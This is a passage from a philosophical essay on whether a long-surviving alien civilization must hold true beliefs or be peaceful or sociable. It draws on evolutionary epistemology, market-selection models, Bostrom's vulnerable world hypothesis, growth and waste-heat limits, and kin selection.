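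Quine claimed only limited accuracy for the survivors. In another passage, quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he supposed that natural selection gave us a sense of which things are alike that was good enough for "reasonable success in our primitive inductions". He thought science later moves away from this animal sense towards its own standards.

### From survival to true beliefs

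In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), the philosopher Stephen Stich sets out the argument more fully to reject it. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we could treat even very exotic creatures on another planet as rational if we had reason to think that natural selection had operated there. Stich reconstructs the reasoning as follows.

1. Natural selection favours ways of reasoning that generally produce true beliefs, because true beliefs generally help an organism to cope with its environment.
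2. A way of reasoning that generally produces true beliefs is rational.
3. So natural selection favours rational ways of reasoning.

To apply this to the unknown intelligence, we would also have to assume that it evolved. If someone built it, or if it has never had rivals, there may have been much less selection against its errors.

Stich denies that selection favours true beliefs (1), and cites experiments by the psychologist John Garcia. Garcia's group gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided that flavour after a single episode, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came up to 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage, or food pellets of an unusual size. They behaved as if they believed that the flavour had made them ill, which was false. Stich suspects that most illnesses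 of wild rats also have nothing to do with distinctive food, which would make most such beliefs false in the wild too. He had no data on this, but his argument requires only that it be possible. Selection could still favour the avoidance, because a rat that gives up a harmless food loses little, while one that eats poison a second time may die.

An invented example shows how a less accurate animal can be more likely to survive. An animal hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, 10 of them caused by a predator. It loses one unit of energy each time it runs away and 200 units each time it fails to run from a predator. A calm animal runs from five of the predators and from four harmless rustles. It is right 99.1 per cent of the time and loses 9 + 5 × 200 = 1,009 units. A nervous animal runs from all ten predators and from 300 harmless rustles. It is right only 70 per cent of the time but loses 310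 units. The calm animal would do better only if it lost less than about 60 units each time it failed to run from a predator.

According to Fox (2024), error management theory holds that minds evolved to minimize the harm from their errors. Roche and Sober show that organisms that risk forming false beliefs can be fitter than those that don't.

But the nervous animal need not believe anything false. It might correctly judge that each rustle it runs from has about a 3 per cent chance of being a predator, and run because a 3 per cent chance of losing 200 units is worse than the certain loss of one. We could not tell from its behaviour whether it overestimates the danger or estimates it correctly and is cautious. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, arguing against naturalism, points out that selection acts on behaviour, which results from beliefs and desires together, so a false belief can be harmless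 if a suitable desire goes with it. He imagines a man who wants to be eaten by a tiger, but who runs from every tiger he sees to look for a better one, because he wrongly thinks the one in front of him is unlikely to eat him. This is possible, but it requires a lucky match between belief and desire. The same belief would not help the man if he wanted to protect his children from the tiger.

Which error is more dangerous can also change. The nervousness that protected its ancestors from predators could destroy a civilization with nuclear missiles, because a false alarm might start a war. Old civilizations could therefore be biased towards seeing threats or towards ignoring them, depending on which error was more often fatal in their past.

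### Fitness and truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues go further than Stich and argue that natural selection drives out organisms that try to perceive the world as it is. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017), which Hoffman co-authored, compares two strategies. Organisms using either strategy know how common each state of the world is, which sensations it tends to cause, and how much fitness it offers. An organism using the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensation and compares the fitness of those states. An organism using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the fitness of all the states that could have caused a sensation, weighted by their probabilities.

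The example has three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3 points of fitness, and two sensations, which we can think of as smells. The first smell comes from the three foods with probabilities 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, and the second with probabilities 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15. The Truth organism assumes each smell comes from the most likely food, which is worth 4 points for the first smell and 3 for the second, so it chooses the first. But the first smell is worth 5 points on average and the second 6.6, because the second is more likely to come from the food worth 20. The Fitness-only organism chooses the second smell and does better on average.

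The "fitness beats truth" theorem generalizes this. If an organism has n possible sensations, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, taken over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, is at least

(n − 3)/(n − 1).

With ten sensations this is 78 per cent, and with a hundred it is 98 per cent.

The proof gets this figure by counting the ways the two strategies could choose the same thing, as if every pairing of choices were equally likely. But both strategies use the same fitness function, so they should agree more often than that. If each sensation could come from only one state of the world, they would always agree. The bound is plausible only if states of the world that look alike often differ greatly and irregularly in fitness.

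The Fitness-only organism needs accurate probabilities for the states of the world, since it uses them to calculate its averages. The Truth organism has the same information but throws away everything except its best guess. So the theorem gives a good reason not to act on a best guess alone, but it does not show that survivors can do without accurate information. Prakash and colleagues conclude instead that perception is not inference about the objective world, and that our senses are more like an interface that hides it. Yet both of the strategies they compare make inferences about the world.

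The main published objection is that an animal with several goals needs more accurate perception than an animal with one. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. This frog would only need to see pools as good or bad, without distinguishing too salty from too fresh. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it must tell the two kinds of bad pool apart.

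Berke and colleagues tested whether accurate perception evolves in simulated creatures that saw eleven quantities of a resource in only two colours. They counted a creature's perception as accurate if every quantity it saw in one colour was smaller than every quantity it saw in the other. A creature that saw both extremes as red and the middle as green did not qualify, although that pattern is ideal when a middling amount is best. Each simulation ran for 1,500 generations. Accurate perception became the most common kind in 8 per cent of simulations when the creatures had one task, 12 per cent when they had five, more than half when they had 200, and 97 per cent when they had 2,000.

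The result holds only if a creature sees things the same way whatever its current goal. Many psychologists think human vision works this way, though others dispute it. In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva proves a general version under the same condition. Selection favours keeping the distinctions that matter to some of a creature's tasks, as far as its capacity allows, while distinctions that never matter can disappear without reducing fitness. The fitness beats truth theorem covers the special case of a single task. A changing environment may have a similar effect to a variety of tasks. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci and colleagues argue that seemingly useless information can then raise fitness, at least up to a point.

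The dispute is therefore mostly about how varied a creature's life is. Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem has a similar condition, since his regulator must prepare for many possible tasks. If we know only that an intelligence is old, we do not know how varied its problems have been.

### Firms that maximize profit

Economists have worked out the inference from survival to rationality in much more detail. In the mid-twentieth century, critics of the standard theory of the firm complained that managers had neither the information nor the tools to maximize profit. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes how Armen Alchian (1950), Milton Friedman (1953) and others replied that managers do not have to make the calculations. They argued that a firm that happens to act like a profit maximizer will prosper and expand, while one that does not will lose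 resources until it closes. Economists can therefore treat the surviving firms as if they all maximized profit.

In 1957, the economist Tjalling Koopmans argued that economists who use natural selection to justify assuming profit maximization should model the selection itself, since it leads to profit maximization only in certain circumstances. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner did so in 1999 for firms with uncertain earnings. They defined a profit-maximizing firm as one that maximizes its expected total dividends, with later dividends discounted. As Blume and Easley report, Dutta and Radner proved that such a firm is practically certain to fail eventually, while firms that follow some other rules can attract investors and have a chance of lasting forever. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all the old firms will eventually be ones that did not maximize profit.

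An invented example shows why. A firm has a reserve of 10 million dollars. Each year it gains a million with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise loses a million, and it closes if the reserve runs out. If it never pays a dividend, it has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting forever, because its reserve tends to grow until losses are very unlikely to exhaust it. But its owners would rather have money now than later, so suppose they take out everything above 10 million. The reserve then never grows, and a run of bad years eventually exhausts it, after about 800 years on average. If we came across such a firm that was 5,000 years old, its age would be strong evidence that it hoarded its profits, because a firm that hoards is several hundred times as likely to last that long as one that pays out.

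The owners who take the dividends are acting rationally, since they care about the money and not the firm. A civilization could likewise rationally spend its reserves on whatever it valued most, even if this made its eventual end certain. The oldest civilizations might be those that kept far larger reserves than their own goals could justify. If so, their age would be evidence against their rationality, unless they valued survival for its own sake.

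Maximizing expected wealth can be just as dangerous. Suppose people repeatedly bet all their money on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. They can split the money between heads and tails, and whatever they put on the correct side doubles while the rest is lost. People who put everything on heads have, on average, 38 times their original stake after 20 tosses, but all of that wealth belongs to the roughly one in 27,000 who has won every toss. The others have nothing. Someone who puts 60 per cent on heads and 40 per cent on tails is never ruined, and after 20 tosses typically has about 50 per cent more than at the start. Blume and Easley cite a result by the mathematician Leo Breiman that the people most likely to survive in the long run are those who maximize the expected logarithm of their returns, rather than the expected returns themselves.

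### Patience and accuracy

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, determine which traders survive when markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on every possible event at every future date. A trader's survival depends on how accurate her probabilities are and on her discount factor β, the weight she gives to consumption in the next period compared with this one. A patient trader has a β close to 1.

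In the simplest version, each trader saves a fraction β of her wealth and divides her savings among the possible events in proportion to the probabilities she gives them. If two traders are equally patient and one thinks an event is twice as likely as the other does, the ratio of her wealth to the other's doubles when the event happens. This is the rule for updating odds by a likelihood ratio, with wealth in place of probability, so Blume and Easley describe the market as a Bayesian learner.

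For events that recur with fixed probabilities, like tosses of a coin, they rank traders by a survival index:

s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q).

Here p is the true probability of an event, q is the probability the trader gives it, and the sum runs over all possible events. The sum is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's beliefs. It is zero if her beliefs are exactly right, and it grows as they get worse. A trader whose index is lower than another's will eventually have almost nothing to consume.

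Suppose that the traders bet on a fair coin. The first has a discount factor of 0.99 but thinks that heads has a probability of 58 per cent. The relative entropy is

½ ln(0.50/0.58) + ½ ln(0.50/0.42) ≈ 0.013,

and ln 0.99 is about −0.010, so her index is about −0.023. The second trader knows that the coin is fair but has a discount factor of 0.97, which gives him an index of about −0.030. The mistaken trader therefore outlasts the accurate one. If they start with equal wealth, she will typically be about 1,700 times as rich as he is after 1,000 tosses, though there is still about a 7 per cent chance that luck has kept him ahead. Her patience would make up for any belief between 40 and 60 per cent. If a third trader were accurate and had a discount factor of 0.98, his index would be about −0.020, and he would outlast them both.

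No amount of patience can save a trader who gives zero probability to something that can happen. Her relative entropy is infinite, and she loses everything the first time it happens. Smaller errors can persist indefinitely if nobody does better. Suppose the true probability of an event is 50 per cent, and the only traders are equally patient and believe it is 58 and 42 per cent. Their errors are equally large, and each of them will hold nearly all the wealth again and again. A trader can also vanish even though he learns the truth, if others learn it faster. Among equally patient traders who learn by Bayes's theorem, those who begin with fewer unknown quantities to estimate learn faster. A trader with one unknown gains on a trader with two by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of time, reaching about a thousand after a million periods.

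The theorem assumes a finite number of traders who live forever, receive some income in every period and maximize expected utility. Each always wants more, values each addition less the more they already have, and would give up almost anything to avoid having nothing. The total amount of goods stays between fixed limits. Under these assumptions, the traders' attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. If the economy grows or shrinks without limit, their preferences about consumption can reverse the ranking. Massari finds that with infinitely many traders, the market can even select against traders with correct beliefs, although prices still become accurate.

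The traders in this model also never die. A mistaken trader vanishes only because someone with a higher index gradually takes over her share. A civilization alone on its planet has no such competitor, so it can keep making an error for a million years as long as the error is not fatal.

### When nobody can bet against an error

If markets are incomplete, so that people cannot bet on everything, accurate traders may be unable to profit from the errors of others. Blume and Easley construct an example with two equally patient traders who both save by buying the same asset. Each unit they invest actually returns two, but one of them is convinced that it will return three. Because he expects so much from saving, he saves more, and the accurate trader has no way to bet against him. In period t, the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth is

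1/(1 + 1.5^(t−1)).

He begins with half and has less than 2 per cent by the eleventh period. In a similar economy with the missing bets added, the optimist would vanish instead. Coury and Sciubba find more generally that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, at least some of which never converge to the truth.

The optimist's error helps him because it makes him do something useful for a bad reason. Similarly, a civilization could survive a war because it had greatly overestimated the danger from asteroids and built deep shelters.

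### Competence in a new setting

Survival is evidence of the abilities an agent would have died without in its own surroundings. If a technological civilization has lasted a million years on a planet that large asteroids hit every few thousand years, it can probably predict orbits, unless someone else protects it. Its age would be no evidence of this ability if asteroids almost never hit its planet. A civilization that has had nuclear weapons for that long probably has some reliable way of not setting them off, but it could still believe that its sun is a god.

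Even a competence that survival supports may be narrow. Stich raises this objection to the claim that a way of reasoning is rational if it generally produces true beliefs (2). He describes a species of toad that can learn from a single experience not to eat a poisonous kind of millipede, but will keep swallowing BBs (small metal pellets for air guns) rolled past it until it is too heavy to jump. Its rule about what to eat works well among the small moving things it normally meets. Shermer's *Perception Deception* describes an Australian jewel beetle whose females are large, brown, shiny and dimpled, like a certain kind of beer bottle. Males mount discarded bottles and stay there until heat, hunger or ants kill them.

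Humans have similar limits. In one experiment that Stich describes, psychologists showed 128 university students four half-hidden cards and asked which they would have to uncover to test an "if … then" rule about circles. Only five answered correctly. But in a test with the same logic, 22 of 24 people correctly chose which envelopes to turn over to check that every sealed one had a fivepenny stamp. People also tend to think a sequence of events more probable than the least probable event in it, which is impossible. Humans have survived so far despite this error, which would make them overestimate both the risk of an accident that requires several failures and the chance that a plan requiring several successes will work.

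Meeting strangers from another star would be new to almost any civilization. Its beliefs about strangers could be badly wrong without ever having harmed it, so its survival is little evidence that they are true. By Dalla Riva's theorem, it might not even have kept the distinctions it would need. A civilization that had pursued many different goals in changing conditions would probably be better prepared, because it would have had more reason to learn about the world in general. Suppose, however, that another had protected itself for a million years by destroying every large object on a collision course with its planet. The rule had never failed because all of those objects were rocks, but the civilization would also apply it to the first visiting ship.

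## Ways of avoiding self-destruction without being peaceful

A civilization might avoid destroying itself without being peaceful. Even the overall risk of self-destruction is a guess. *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020) simulates the history of life in the Galaxy in steps of a million years, with a set chance that intelligent life annihilates itself in each step. The researchers had no data for estimating that chance, so they tried 0, 0.5 and 0.99.

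### What self-destruction requires

A disposition to attack cannot end a civilization by itself. Someone must also have the capacity to end it, and whatever normally restrains them must fail. The physician John Sotos has a simple formula for the combined risk. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, supposes that E people, groups or states each have the means to end their civilization, and that each has a chance P of doing so in any year, whether from hatred, stupidity or faulty equipment. The chance of surviving y years is then

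(1 − P)^(Ey),

and if P is small, half of all such civilizations will have ended after about 0.7/(EP) years.

E measures capacity. P combines disposition and restraint, because it is the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that nothing stops them. Suppose one civilization's members are ten times as likely to try as another's, but its police stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts, while the gentler civilization stops only 900. If the same number of people have the means in each, the more aggressive civilization has a tenth of the gentler one's risk.

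Some disasters require no aggression. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few people bent on destruction, perhaps one in a million, would be enough. If a nuclear first strike were safe for whoever launched it, states with ordinary motives might strike for fear that their rivals would. If the climate were several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide, billions of people could ruin it by driving and farming. An experiment could also have a catastrophic side effect that nobody foresaw. Bostrom remarks that the safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, but only the easy bomb requires people who want destruction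 for its own sake.

Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilization leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals, nothing reliably stops states, and people's motives vary widely. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defines devastation as the death of 15 per cent of the population or the loss of half the world's output for more than a decade, which is well short of the end of a civilization. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If Bostrom is right, though, the most reliable ways to avoid devastation are policing and global government, neither of which requires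 people to become kinder.

### Seven routes to survival

The table lists seven ways in which a civilization could avoid destroying itself, and what each would lead us to expect of its conduct.

| Route | Why the civilization survives | Conduct at home | Conduct towards outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant power | No rival has the weapons | Order, probably by force | Neither peace nor aggression |
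| Mass surveillance | Police stop attempts early | Order by force | Neither |
| Mutual deterrence | Each side fears retaliation | Hostility without all-out war | Neither |
| Stagnation | Nobody builds the weapons | Often aggression | No means of reaching them |
| Dispersal | Some sites always survive | Neither | Neither, but probably expansion |
| Robust bodies or backups | Losses are not final | Neither, though war costs less | Neither |
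| Luck | The disaster happens not to occur | Neither | Neither |

A single power that suppresses all its rivals reduces E to one. Bostrom notes that one superpower could do this if it were dominant enough to impose its will on the rest of the world in an emergency. On a smaller scale, the Tokugawa shoguns kept Japan almost free of war for some 250 years, partly by holding the families of regional lords hostage in the capital. They showed little interest in foreign conquest. The early Roman emperors kept most of their provinces at peace for about two centuries while their armies conquered Britain and Dacia. An observer who knew only that each state had suppressed civil war could not have told which one was conquering foreign territory.

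Surveillance could stop individuals from destroying a civilization. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear. Software interprets the recordings in real time and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output. Such a system could stop a lone bomb-maker but not the government that ran it. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' firm control over their own people, which allowed them to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He also warns that these powers would help a despotic regime put down rebellions. A civilization that survived this way might therefore be orderly but still have violence, even at home.

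The Cold War is the obvious example of deterrence within a single civilization. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, mainly because neither could find and sink all of the other's missile submarines. Before then, American war plans had leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. The two countries did not need to trust each other, and they supported opposite sides in wars from Korea to Afghanistan. But deterrence depends on technology, and a good way of tracking submarines could have ended it. Deterrence also does nothing to restrain people who do not mind dying. It has to work every year, and by Sotos's formula, two rivals have an even chance of lasting a thousand years only if each has less than a 0.035 per cent chance per year of ending civilization.

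A civilization might also never build the dangerous technology. Brin suggests that most intelligent species may get stuck in feudalism. In nearly all human societies that had farming and metals, he argues, a small class of lords and priests ruled an impoverished majority. Men with swords could take other men's wives and wheat, so they left more descendants, whose priority was keeping what they had inherited. As a result, science stagnated. Elsewhere in the Galaxy, such rulers might never allow spaceflight, for fear of upsetting the social order. Brin regards modern societies, with their large middle class and regulated competition, as a recent exception that cheaters are always trying to undo.

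This is only one of his ten favourite explanations for the silence of the sky, and all the evidence for it comes from one species. Feudal lords also fought each other, and their competition spread gunpowder weapons across Europe, so lasting stagnation would probably require a single hierarchy that covered the planet. The argument from survival concerns civilizations with powerful technology, so lords who had only swords would not contradict it. A better counterexample would be a ruling caste that already had nuclear weapons and radio telescopes, and then banned any research that might let its subjects make plagues. Bostrom considers a general halt to invention unrealistic for humanity, but thinks it sensible to avoid particular technologies, such as cheaper ways of enriching uranium with lasers. A warlike government could have the same reason to avoid them as a peaceful one.

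Dispersal can protect even a civilization with no restraint. Suppose the uncontrolled aggressive kind from the earlier example, which has a 20 per cent risk of destroying itself in any century, occupies ten planets. Each planet's population runs this risk independently, and the survivors resettle any empty planets before the next century begins. The civilization ends only if all ten populations destroy themselves in the same century, which has a chance of 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. It therefore has about a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting a million years, during which planetary populations will destroy themselves about 20,000 times.

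The example is optimistic, because ships that can carry settlers can probably carry weapons. If each century also brought a one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that reached all ten planets, the civilization would have only an even chance of lasting about 70,000 years. It would also have to survive long enough to spread, and Sotos expects civilizations to master biotechnology well before they can settle other stars. Human history offers a partial parallel on one planet. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, argue that past collapses were all local. When the Western Roman Empire fell, the Eastern one survived and even benefited from no longer having to support it, and other societies took over much of what Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá had built.

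A civilization whose members are hard to kill or easy to restore can survive wars that would destroy others. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are thriving cities today, and seed banks, which Jackson and Criado-Perez mention, would help farmers start again after a collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a study of collapse and recovery, points out that a civilization that persists for a thousand years may spend much of that time dormant or rebuilding. Its long record could therefore include several ruinous wars. Minds running on designed software could be copied, but Sotos suspects they would be less varied than evolved organisms, so a single piece of malware might destroy them more easily. Where backups do work, they remove one of the strongest reasons to avoid war.

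A civilization can survive by luck without being peaceful, and human survival may owe a good deal to luck. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, they calculated that a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two forms of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it fortunate that they made their mistake in the yield calculation rather than the atmospheric one. A peaceful civilization testing nuclear bombs for digging canals could also have made such a mistake about the atmosphere.

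### Destruction by overuse

A civilization can also ruin its planet by overusing its resources. NASA's *Do Intelligent Civilizations Across the Galaxies Self-Destruct?* (2017) describes this kind of self-destruction as the unintended result of an instinct for unsustainable expansion. The planetary scientist David Grinspoon, whose book prompted the article, disagrees and thinks humans will more likely than not avoid it. A warlike society with a stable economy could escape this kind of ruin even if a peaceful one with a growing economy did not.

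The astrophysicist Adam Frank considers climate change a general problem for any species that uses a lot of energy. Centauri Dreams' *Drake Equation* (2015) reports his argument that burning fuel always changes the atmosphere to some degree, and that on some planets even small changes can have large effects on the climate. Civilizations on such planets would face a climate crisis early. A civilization's survival could therefore depend as much on its planet as on its character.

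Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, use the limits to growth to explain why we see no sign of other civilizations. If settlers kept moving to new stars at a tenth of the speed of light, they would cross most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years, and the Galaxy's disc is about ten billion years old. If civilizations grow exponentially, one should have reached us by now. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that none can sustain exponential growth for long, and that those that try either collapse or slow down. A slow-growing civilization could exist today without having reached Earth.

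*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) assumes that other civilizations face the same limits to growth as humans, and that human history shows what happens at those limits. It cites the !Kung San of the Kalahari as people who do not expand exponentially, and Easter Island as a society whose population fell sharply after it used up its resources (a history that some archaeologists dispute). Neither society had the technology to leave the planet. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) adds that limits to growth may not be enough to explain why we see no other civilizations if they bind only some civilizations, and only before those civilizations start to colonize.

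Like von Hoerner's arithmetic, the theory implies that an old civilization has probably grown slowly. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that shortages can cause or worsen violent conflict, so such a civilization would have one less reason to fight. It could still fight for other reasons, such as religion or revenge.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, start from research on cities. Wages, patents, crime and total energy use all grow faster than a city's population N. Several of these quantities are proportional to N^β, with β at about 1.2, so a city twice as large has about 2.3 times as much of them. When growth feeds on itself in this way, the equations lead to an infinite population within a finite time. In reality the city must either collapse or find an innovation that resets its growth. The time before it needs the next one is roughly proportional to

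1/N^(β−1).

With β at 1.2, a thousandfold increase in population shortens this interval to about a quarter of its length. Wong and Bartlett propose that a planet connected by something like the internet behaves as one enormous city, which eventually needs innovations faster than it can produce them and burns out. A civilization can avoid this through what they call a homeostatic awakening, in which it sees where it is heading and gives up unlimited growth for stability. It must do so early enough to work out how to change course. They expect civilizations to be either short-lived or very long-lived, depending on whether they manage it.

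The model assumes that the growth equation is right for cities, that social contact causes the faster growth, that a connected planet follows the same law, and that aliens form something like cities. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that they have no evidence yet for the hypothesis as a whole. Jackson and Criado-Perez object to extending the model from cities to civilizations, because governments can watch what happens in one city and prevent it in others. They also note that the law varies between places. In India, crime has an exponent of about 0.87, so it grows more slowly than population.

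Awakening doesn't have to bring peace either. Wong and Bartlett give three historical examples on a smaller scale. In one, the number of nuclear warheads fell from over 70,000 to under 14,000, but the countries that made these cuts still aim their remaining missiles at each other. The other two, the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the moratorium on whaling, had little to do with how people treated one another. Wong and Bartlett even allow that a civilization might reach stability by accident, for example if virtual worlds absorbed nearly all of its members' attention.

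Waste heat sets a firmer limit, because it follows from thermodynamics. Almost all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much this heat would warm a planet. If T is the planet's normal temperature above absolute zero, S the starlight reaching it, A the fraction it reflects and Q the waste heat per square metre, the temperature rises by

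T × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1].

On Earth, the waste heat from energy use, Q, is now only about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases humans have added. But Q grows with energy use. Balbi and Lingam assume that warming of 6°C is enough to risk a collapse of biodiversity, and that a planet like Earth starts losing its water at about 42°C of warming. If energy use grew by 1 per cent a year from today's level, their formula gives about 630 years until the lower threshold and 840 until the higher one. At 2 per cent, the average since the industrial revolution, the times are half as long.

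Their climate model is very simple, and they assume that growth stays constant and nobody shades the planet or moves it further from its star. Greater efficiency makes little difference, because at 1 per cent growth, cutting waste heat to a tenth would gain only about 230 years.

Balbi and Lingam see three possible outcomes: extinction, an end to growth, or a move into space, where a civilization could generate energy and shed heat over a much larger area. A planet-bound civilization that has used advanced technology for a million years must therefore have kept its energy use almost constant. A military dictatorship could do this as well as a commune. If the civilization moved into space, it had a strong reason to take over other worlds.

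### Whether enforcement can last

A defender of the argument from survival could reply that several of these routes work for centuries but not for a million years. On a single planet, every faction that could end the civilization has to restrain itself in every generation. Police and treaties sometimes fail, so perhaps only a deep disposition against violence, shared by everyone, could prevent self-destruction for a million years.

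Sotos estimated how many people might soon be able to misuse biotechnology by counting those who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years, and found almost 180,000. If each could end civilization, an even chance of lasting a million years would require each person's annual chance of doing so to be below one in 260 billion. No human police force comes close to being that reliable. The East German security ministry had about 90,000 staff for some 16 million people, and the state still collapsed after forty years.

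But dispositions would also have to be nearly perfect, because a single exception could be fatal. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the danger from an easily made weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent. We do not know how many such people it would take, even to within several factors of ten, so halving their number makes a difference only if the true figure lies in a narrow range. Dispositions could also weaken in any of the about 40,000 human generations that make up a million years.

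Enforcement can at least reduce the number of people who have the means of self-destruction. If only one authority had them, the annual risk of self-destruction would have to be below about one in 1.4 million for an even chance of surviving a million years. Transfers of power would probably be the most dangerous moments. If each regime lasted a thousand years, there would be about a thousand transfers, and the risk at each would have to be below 0.07 per cent for an even chance of surviving them all.

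No human government has a record like that, but most had foreign rivals. The Tokugawa regime, for example, fell within fifteen years of American warships arriving. A world government would have no such rivals, and Bostrom worries that a bad one might never allow anyone to try an alternative. It could also use education or genetic engineering to shape its subjects' dispositions. Their restraint might then be deep and lasting but consist of obedience, so they would go a million years without using their weapons and still use them on strangers when ordered to.

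The reply therefore has some merit. A civilization's very long survival on one planet is evidence that it was protected by something that rarely fails, unlike ordinary policing or deterrence. That could be a disposition, but it need only be a disposition against the few acts that would end the civilization. Germany and Britain bombed each other's cities for years during the Second World War, but, whether from fear or revulsion, neither used the large stocks of poison gas it held throughout the war against the other's troops or cities.

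## Whether a surviving intelligence must be sociable

Avoiding the few acts that would end a civilization requires much less than sociability, the disposition to live and cooperate with other agents. But there is a separate argument that an unknown intelligence must be sociable. The anthropologist Douglas Raybeck recalls starting from a version of this argument in *Predator Prey Models and Contact Considerations* (1994). He expected extraterrestrials to be at least as likely to be kind as hostile, because they would have mastered complex technology, survived their own evolution and learned to cooperate well enough to build a high civilization. His research made him much less optimistic about their kindness, but he still thought that intelligence and social life tend to develop together.

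### From technology to sociability

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Advanced technology requires more knowledge than one mind can build up.
2. Many minds can build up knowledge together only if they cooperate.
3. Lasting cooperation requires social dispositions.
4. This intelligence has advanced technology.
5. So it is sociable.

None of the premises is about survival. Suppose we think an intelligence is equally likely to be sociable or solitary, and that both kinds are equally likely to survive. Learning that it has survived leaves the odds even. Now suppose that one in a hundred sociable species develops advanced technology, but only one in ten thousand solitary species does. Learning that the intelligence has advanced technology then raises the probability that it is sociable from 50 to 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, but if we know only that an intelligence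 has survived, we have no reason to use the 99 per cent figure.

There is good evidence that human technology needs many minds (1). *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) describes human societies as collective brains, in which inventions come from lucky mistakes, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. The rate of invention depends on how many people can learn from one another, how faithfully they pass on what they know, and how much they differ. People need to specialize because someone with learning capacity b who studies M subjects can devote only b/M to each.

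Solitary species would find it hard to start developing cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what earlier ones knew. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* simulates how such culture evolves. If the simulated animals already learn mostly from one another, cumulative culture evolves under a wide range of conditions once they copy with a fidelity above 0.85, where 1 is perfect. If they start out learning mostly by themselves, the threshold is close to 1.

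However, people need to specialize because they have short lives and limited memories. A being that lived for a million years and took ten years to master each subject could master 100,000 of them, if it could remember them all. The argument is therefore much weaker for a single long-lived mind than for a species like ours.

The links from shared knowledge to cooperation (2) and from cooperation to social dispositions (3) both have exceptions. The Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev designed a bomber while a prisoner of the secret police, in a laboratory that did not depend on goodwill. After his release, his design bureau copied the American B-29 without Boeing's cooperation, using aircraft that had landed in the Soviet Far East. But Tupolev had learned engineering from willing teachers, and a solitary species could hardly organize the staff to run a prison. So advanced technology probably requires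 some sociability somewhere, at least among creatures with limits like ours, though not every useful exchange has to be friendly.

### Kin selection and reciprocal altruism

Natural selection favours individuals that leave more offspring than others, so it may seem unlikely to produce animals that help one another. One explanation is kin selection, in which a gene for helping spreads because the helper's relatives are likely to carry it too. The biologist W. D. Hamilton stated the condition in 1964. As Allen (2025) explains in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, selection favours helping if

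rb > c,

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is the genetic relatedness between them. We can measure the benefit and the cost in expected offspring. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose that helping costs an animal one offspring and gives the recipient three more. If the recipient is a sibling, rb is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so the gene spreads. If the recipient is a cousin, rb is only 0.375, and the cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for the gene to spread.

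Hamilton's rule is harder to apply when benefits don't add up. Two wolves may be able to kill an elk that neither could kill alone, so no single value of b describes the benefit of one wolf's help. Matthijs van Veelen's *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) handles such cases by adding terms to the rule. Allen also points out that biologists cannot directly measure the costs and benefits even on Earth, so we could hardly calculate how helpful an unknown species would be.

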